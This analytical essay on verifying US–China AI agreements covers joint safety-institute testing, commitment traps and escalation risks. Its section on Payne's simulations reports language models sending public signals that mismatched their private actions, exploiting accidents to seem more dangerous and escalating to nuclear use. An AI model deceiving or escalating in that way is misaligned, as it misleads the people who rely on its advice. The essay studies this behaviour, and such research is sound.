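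The paper discusses how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Its proposed next steps are modest: more testing, and talks with public authorities and industry. It says the methods vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements both countries would accept will take further research. The paper is better evidence that experts from both countries can work on the problem together than that either government is ready to install such tools.

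Joint research could reveal secrets, help a rival build stronger AI or let one side hide a backdoor in shared equipment. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider these risks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and still find verification one of the more suitable subjects. They cite a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

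### Joint testing by safety institutes

Joint testing by government AI safety institutes is the closest thing to a shared facility now in operation. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore but not China, launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In the first exercise, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, its use of different languages and its tendency to invent facts, to learn whether different institutes could run the same tests and get comparable results. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud.

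Bucknall and colleagues treat joint testing by the American and British institutes as real collaboration, because the institutes did something together. They contrast it with the statement ministers signed in Seoul, which only declared shared aims. Any shared facility that ran safety tests on declared models would also need common test methods.

The exercises left out the hardest parts of verification. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, so the institutes had no secret model to protect, and no member had to prove that the model being tested was the one it used. A pilot by the UK institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined came closer technically, using existing on-chip security features to run confidential safety tests. American and Chinese testers could first repeat the network's exercises on a public model, then try the confidential equipment on the same model before either side trusted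 it with confidential information.

Scholefield and colleagues propose giving a network of institutes the authority to pause AI development. The institutes have no such authority today, and the British one has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

### What a state could take back

If a verification agreement collapsed, its members could recover some of their investment. They would lose most of the money spent on a shared data centre, but could reuse or sell the chips. The money spent on research would be gone, though much of the knowledge would remain useful, since better chip security protects a company from theft with or without a treaty.

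Access is the easiest thing to withdraw, since a government could expel inspectors or disconnect the taps in a day. Under Cankaya's plan, however, its rival would notice as soon as the hashes stopped arriving. That warning would be valuable if the government then needed a year to gain a dangerous lead, but much less so if it needed a month.

A state cannot take back knowledge it has shared, but some knowledge loses value faster than the rest. The design of an AI model may be out of date within a year, whereas a list of data centres could help a rival choose targets for as long as the buildings stand. Engineers who helped to design a sensor will also remember how to evade it. If the hashing system worked as intended, a state that left after several years would have revealed the locations of its chips and many test results, but little about its models. If a leak in the system had allowed a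 model to be stolen, the state could not get it back.

The location of a shared data centre also matters, because the host country could keep the building and its chips if the agreement ended. This would give the other side something to lose by leaving, as escrowed chips would, but it might also tempt the host to end the agreement. A neutral host would be less likely to favour either side, although a superpower might doubt that the host could resist pressure from the other superpower.

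### Building before there is a treaty

In September 2026, Scott Bessent explained why the United States would not pause AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress). Verification could show Washington whether China had paused, though it would not make China willing to do so. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now. If an accident changed both governments' minds, a five-year wait for verification equipment would delay an agreement.

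*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will. The argument for starting early is strongest for chip accounting, because lost records are hard to reconstruct. If 5 per cent of AI chips went untraced, that would be about a million chips today. If tracking began when the world had 60 million chips, the same share would be 3 million, enough for dozens of large hidden sites.

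The danger of leaks is a good reason to delay installing equipment in working data centres. Research can go ahead because engineers can test taps and sealed facilities on public models, where a leak would do little harm. Neither government has to let the other near its best models until it gets something in return.

False confidence is a more serious problem. A system might check declared data centres almost perfectly while a hidden one operated without any checks. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could also build a copy of the monitoring equipment, practise attacks on it in secret and use only those that worked. Even a perfect check shows only that a state has followed the rule, and a model trained within an agreed limit on computing power could still be dangerous.

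Governments can reduce this risk by paying skilled outsiders to try to defeat the system before relying on it. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then having world-class experts attack the designs, and only then mass-producing the equipment. It would also help to publish an estimate of how large a violation the system could miss, so that people don't mistake a report of no violations for proof that nobody is cheating.

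The research would waste little money if no treaty followed, since the grants Baker and colleagues list total less than $15 million. Equipping millions of chips for verification could waste billions, so it makes sense to wait until governments have agreed on what to check. Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that some tools can check several rules while others serve only one. Amodo has a commercial interest in the subject, but the distinction is useful because the more flexible tools are a safer investment while the rules are unknown.

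A jointly built data centre is harder to justify this early. Bucknall and colleagues mention ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together and that is running nine years late. A verification centre would be far simpler, but a similar delay would leave it with equipment designed for chips no longer in use. Small test facilities that each country built to a common design would be quicker to replace, and the two governments could still link them or move them to neutral ground if they reached an agreement.

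## Whether pledges lock parties in and cause escalation

Better verification makes it more likely that someone will detect a breach. The other party then has to decide whether to punish it, and a government that has publicly promised punishment may feel it must follow through, even if doing so has become dangerous. That would be lock-in, which means that a party would lose more by abandoning a commitment than by carrying it out, even when carrying it out has become harmful.

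### Holding back and hitting back

The classic argument that commitments cause escalation is about promises to punish. A government that can't get out of a promise to punish cheating may attack over a breach that turns out to be trivial or imaginary. A government that can't get out of a promise to limit its AI instead risks falling behind a rival that cheats. That could be disastrous, but the promise itself only pushes the government towards restraint.

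An AI agreement usually needs both a promise of restraint and a threat to punish cheating, because there is no penalty for cheating unless a rival will impose one. A more credible threat strengthens the promise, but it also makes a mistaken accusation more dangerous.

Fearon found that tied hands serve leaders better on average than sunk costs, despite a greater risk of war, which helps to explain why leaders accept that risk. A made-up case shows how a pledge can both help a leader and make war more likely. Suppose a disputed island is worth 20 to a leader and a war over it would bring a net loss of 10. If a rival seizes the island, the leader will let it go rather than lose 10 by fighting. Now suppose the leader publicly vows to fight and would lose 15 in reputation by retreating. Fighting becomes the better choice, and a rival that understands this will usually stay away.

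If the rival stays away nine times in ten, the vow is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 to the leader on average. It also creates a 10 per cent chance of a war that would not otherwise happen. Spending 15 on a military parade would not create this risk, because retreating would still be the better choice.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* finds that a country with higher audience costs is more inclined to start disputes, because it expects to stand firm while its opponent backs down. But higher audience costs would make the world more peaceful overall, because they discourage opponents from starting disputes. That benefit depends on opponents noticing the costs, and the survey experiments on how foreigners judge democracies suggest that opponents often don't notice them.

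### The commitment trap

The best-known account of how a threat can trap its maker is Sagan (2000), *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*. In the 1990s the United States deliberately left unclear whether it would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Sagan argued against even hinting at nuclear retaliation, because if an enemy attacked anyway, the president would feel compelled to carry it out to protect a reputation for keeping commitments. Sagan called this the commitment trap.

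He lists five things that make a nuclear threat credible: the interests at stake, the likely harm from counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage from not following through. An enemy can estimate the first four before a crisis begins, and a president's threat gives it no reason to revise them. A threat adds credibility mainly by increasing the damage from not following through, which is also the source of the extra danger.

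Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an enemy will use poison gas and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that the president will respond with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is 1 per cent. If a threat cuts the chance of a gas attack to 4 per cent but raises the chance of nuclear retaliation after an attack to 75 per cent, the overall chance of nuclear use triples to 3 per cent. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how much worse nuclear use would be than a gas attack.

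Sagan's main historical evidence is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In September, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. After American aircraft found the missiles in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He thought that doing nothing after his warning would increase the risks. When Kennedy announced the naval blockade, he also committed the United States to treating any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack and retaliating in full. This may have discouraged a deliberate launch, but it would also have put him under great pressure to start a nuclear war over an accidental one.

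Sagan goes rather far in saying that a commitment trap caused the crisis. Kennedy would have faced demands to act against missiles so close to Florida even if he had said nothing in September. Still, Kennedy's remark was private, so he had little reason to pretend that he felt bound.

### Whether leaders stay out of the trap

Historians and political scientists have looked for this kind of trap in other crises and mostly failed to find it. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which domestic audience costs mattered much. They give four reasons:

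- Leaders think it unwise to commit themselves unambiguously, and nearly always keep some flexibility.
- Voters care more about the results of a policy than about whether a leader's actions match their words.
- Voters who care about national honour do so whether or not the leader has made a threat.
- Authoritarian governments don't understand democratic audience costs in the way the theory requires.

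They found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs appeared only in a few cases where the public was already hawkish, and in those cases it is hard to tell whether voters objected to the leader breaking their word or to the weak policy.

Snyder and Borghard also draw on an older study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing of threats in twentieth-century crises. That study found no threat that created a commitment the threatener did not already have. Leaders typically warned of grave consequences without saying what, where or when. If the opponent went ahead, they could say that its action was not the kind they had meant, or that some minor response had fulfilled the threat. Almost all explicit ultimatums came from leaders who had already decided to fight.

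The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to similar conclusions in *Audience Costs* (2012). As Slantchev summarises the argument, democratic leaders could tie their hands but prefer not to, opponents ignore them when they do, and other factors better explain how crises end. Slantchev objects that part of this argument rebuts a claim the theory does not make, namely that democracies are better at creating audience costs. This objection defends the model but does little to show that the mechanism often matters.

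This is strong evidence that voters seldom force leaders into wars over the wording of a pledge, but weaker evidence against Sagan's trap, which also involves reputation abroad. Kennedy's advisers worried that if the United States failed to respond in Cuba, the Soviet government would doubt American promises to defend Berlin, whatever American voters thought.

Kennedy treated his September warnings as a commitment even though they were vague and specified no military action. Governments also find it hard to stay vague. Sagan describes how American officials in the 1990s repeatedly went beyond the official policy. In 1998, for example, a general told reporters that the United States would use nuclear weapons against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. Scott Bessent has given three versions of the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, which suggests that officials have not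 become more careful.

Ambiguous threats also lose credibility once earlier ones are revealed as bluffs. President George H. W. Bush privately ruled out nuclear retaliation in the 1991 Gulf War, even if Iraq used chemical weapons, and later disclosed this in his memoirs. Sagan worried that future presidents would have to make more explicit threats to avoid seeming to bluff again.

Leaders may also be less cautious about speaking publicly when more is at stake. *Going Private*, a study of American behaviour in international crises from 1946 to 1994, found that presidents were less likely to speak publicly about potential adversaries when US security interests were modest. A rival on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage would threaten major security interests, so leaders' silence in smaller disputes may be a poor guide to how they would act.

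### Four ways a pledge about AI could escalate

The table lists four routes to escalation that come up in arguments about AI and separates what has happened, in some cases with other weapons, from what remains conjecture.

| Route | Closest real event | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A government has to carry out a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project | Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 | One nuclear power attacking another's data centres to make good a threat |
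| A government takes a suspected breach for a dash to dominance | The United States read Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, and invaded in 2003 | A false alarm under an AI agreement leading to an attack |
| A reassuring measure reveals a capability that rivals fear | METR's November reports revealed how fast AI development was accelerating inside Anthropic | A rival government taking drastic action because of such a disclosure |
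| Governments rush to commit first | None close; Snyder and Diesing found no threats that created new commitments | The whole sequence |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. The prospect of sabotage is supposed to deter the attempt. Delaney reads this argument as a self-interested case for pre-emptive war, and thinks it more likely than not that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

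A deterrent threat needs a line that the other side can recognise, and critics such as Mazarr see no obvious one in AI development. A government could set the line at, say, 10²⁷ operations for a single training run. But as methods improve, a model trained with far fewer might be dangerous, while one just over the line might be harmless. If a rival trained that harmless model, the government would have to attack for no good reason or appear to have been bluffing. If the government gave no figure, the rival would have to guess how far it could go, and might guess wrong.

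Preparing for sabotage can lock a government in even if it has said nothing in public. Malicious code hidden in a rival's data centres would make fighting more attractive to the government that planted it, as a mobilised army does in Slantchev's model. The government would also lose the code as soon as the rival found it, which would be a reason to use it early in a crisis.

Researchers disagree sharply about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the low extreme. They also criticize a later paper by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, which says states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence but does not consider whether a state could deliberately earn that trust.

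A suspected breach could cause trouble even under an agreement that both sides were keeping. Suppose two countries have paused AI development, and there is a 2 per cent chance that one is secretly preparing to race ahead. Its rival's monitors would raise an alarm in 80 per cent of such cases, and in 5 per cent of cases where nothing was wrong. If an alarm sounds, the chance of real cheating is

0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05),

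or about 25 per cent. Three alarms in four are false. But in one of the examples from Patell and Guest's game, a danger of just over 5 per cent was enough to make a state attack. For a government in that position, an alarm that was probably false would still be a reason for war.

Unusual power use at a data centre would be ordinary business without a pause, but is alarming under one. The agreement also lets the accused country clear its name by admitting inspectors, which is why fast inspections matter so much in a pause. Gan's model of a pause suggests that the rival of a suspected cheat would have less and less time to investigate. But governments don't always react hastily, as Washington's slow response in the INF dispute shows.

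Reassurance can backfire by drawing attention to what it is supposed to make safe. In the earlier example, China saw an 8 per cent risk of American domination. Suppose new American rules on secret AI weapons halve China's estimate of the chance that the United States would abuse a decisive strategic advantage, from 40 to 20 per cent. But the rules also make China think a breakthrough is coming, so it raises its estimate of the chance that the United States will get such an advantage, if one is possible, from 40 to 90 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance that one is possible, the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 9 per cent, slightly higher than before.

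Patell and Guest note that a frightened government might instead develop and deploy its own AI more recklessly, which seems likelier than war. METR's November reports are only a partial example of this route, because METR wrote them for the public and not to reassure Beijing.

The idea of a rush to commit comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other can still steer. Suppose the payoff is 10 for forcing the other side to give way, −10 for giving way, −100 for a crash, and 0 for each side if both stay flexible. If there is a chance *x* that the other side is committing at the same moment, committing is worth 10(1 − *x*) − 100*x* on average, and staying flexible is worth −10*x*. Committing is better whenever *x* is below 10 per cent. Two governments that each put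 the chance below that level may therefore both commit, which leads to the crash.

Promises of restraint don't create a rush to commit first, because each side would like the other to go first. The usual problem is delay, as with AI companies that offer to pause if everyone else does. The danger comes from promises to retaliate or to refuse some demand for ever. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* makes the same distinction for future AI systems that bargain with each other. Better ways of making binding commitments could stabilise agreements that benefit everyone, but they would also make threats more effective.

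Automation could make it easier for a government to commit itself to a threat by giving up control over whether to carry it out. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government that believed this would have a reason to break its promise to keep weapons under human control.

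### Nuclear crises played by language models

Payne's own study simulates how threats can lead to nuclear war, with language models leading two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games covered seven kinds of crisis. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

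In each turn, both sides moved at once. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

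At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

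The signals were often misleading. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of low-level moves, but went further than announced in 70 per cent of middle-level ones. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to other models. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, partly because opponents had learned to expect restraint.

Payne concludes that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, and calls this a "credibility trap". The evidence is thin, because each model played itself only once. When Claude played itself, both sides were highly credible and the game ended in 7 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, both sides were also highly credible, but the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini's game against itself ended in 9 turns, although neither side was credible. These differences could easily come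 from the models or from chance.

The rules also help to explain the lack of concessions. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that gained enough territory won outright. The game could otherwise end through surrender, mutual destruction or running out of turns, but not through a settlement. Leaders in a real crisis can end it by trading concessions, as Kennedy did when he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

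The simulation is therefore weak evidence about human leaders. Payne did not have people play the same games. An earlier study that he cites, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, though he adds that eighty years without nuclear use could be partly due to luck. The results are more relevant to governments that might take advice from such models in a crisis.

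The games don't test Fearon's mechanism either, since a model that broke its word lost credibility with its opponent but faced no voters. The effect of deadlines is more suggestive. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's escalation typically peaked at nuclear preparations, but when it faced defeat by a fixed date, it typically reached the brink of all-out war. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

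### Ways out, and what they cost

Negotiators can reduce the risk of lock-in by making commitments conditional, temporary or easier to leave. But each of these changes also helps governments that want to break their word.

Many company frameworks make restraint conditional on what rivals do. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would make it conditional on how dangerous a model is. Government safety institutes would evaluate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, at intervals during its development and with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that work on it paused. Unlike some other proposals,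 the treaty would not exempt an international research laboratory.

A state would give up less under this conditional AI safety treaty than under a general pause, and would have less reason to leave. But the pause would depend on a judgement about whether models are dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He recommends more conclusive tests, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that a model is safe. When the evidence is unclear, their rule could make a conditional pause permanent, while a rule that requires proof of danger could prevent any pause from starting.

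Institutes might also get deep access only to models from their own country. The United States and China would then each have to trust the other's institute to report accurately on the other's models. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could reduce suspicion through inspections, but they leave enforcement to the member states. Their list of provisions has no exit clause, so a state that rejected a finding would have no agreed way to leave.

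Expiry dates limit how long a bad agreement can do harm, and they make agreements easier to reach because governments haggle less over terms that won't last. But they also give states less reason to comply as the date approaches. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 a month to a state, cheating would gain it 10 once, and the other side would end the agreement on discovering the cheating. With a year left, the state would lose up to 24 by cheating, but with four months left it would lose at most 8, which is less than it would gain. Its rival can make the same calculation and may cheat sooner.

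The parties can lessen this by negotiating a renewal well before the end. For a pause on AI development, an early review date would make sense anyway, since in Gan's example the pause stops being worthwhile to at least one side after about 19 months. GPT-5.2's behaviour near deadlines is also a weak reason not to leave the talks until the last week.

A graduated response lets a government react to a suspected breach without going straight to the heaviest penalty. It might ask for an explanation, then demand an inspection, then withhold some benefit of the agreement, and only then cut off chip supplies or leave the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues under which states would restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not meet international standards. Such a penalty harms a country without threatening its survival, and the government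 that imposes it can later lift it. Snapback in the Iran deal, by contrast, was a single heavy penalty that could be used only once.

Small first penalties do little to deter small breaches, however, and a patient cheat could commit a series of them. Escalating in steps also takes time. Five two-month steps would take 10 months. That is less than the 12 months a lagging country needs to catch up at the start of Gan's pause, but more than the 6 months or less it would need after two years. The parties would have to shorten the steps as the pause went on, which would leave them less time to discover that an alarm was false.

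Hotlines, such as the planned US–China incident channel, cost almost nothing to set up and could help clear up accidents and false alarms. In Payne's games, neither side could prove that a move had been a mistake, and some models exploited their own accidents to look more dangerous. A real government could support its explanation with logs or an inspection. But a government that is cheating can use the same channel to stall by promising an explanation, so its rival should delay a response only if evidence follows quickly.

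Withdrawal clauses are the most direct remedy for lock-in, but they also weaken a promise the most. A state that can leave with few consequences has little to fear from the penalty for cheating, much like a company that can expel its evaluators. A promise holds only if the temptation to break it is smaller than both the penalty for cheating and the losses from leaving openly.

A notice period reduces what a state gains from leaving. Suppose a state would gain 10 by leaving and lose 6 in reputation. If its rival could use the notice period to catch up, and this cut the gain to 5, the state would stay. The INF Treaty required six months' notice. For AI, the right period depends on how quickly the leaving state could pull ahead and how long its rival would need to prepare. But a government that announced its departure from an AI pause would also be telling its rival when the danger would begin,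 and the rival might prefer to act before then.

Ideally, a treaty would be easy to leave for a state whose partner had cheated and hard to leave for everyone else. Negotiators could arrange this by letting a victim of cheating leave at once and making other members wait a year. Someone would then have to decide whether the cheating had happened. In the INF dispute, Russia denied the American accusation, and no neutral body had the power to rule on it. An AI treaty could create such a body, but each superpower would have to accept that the body might rule against it.
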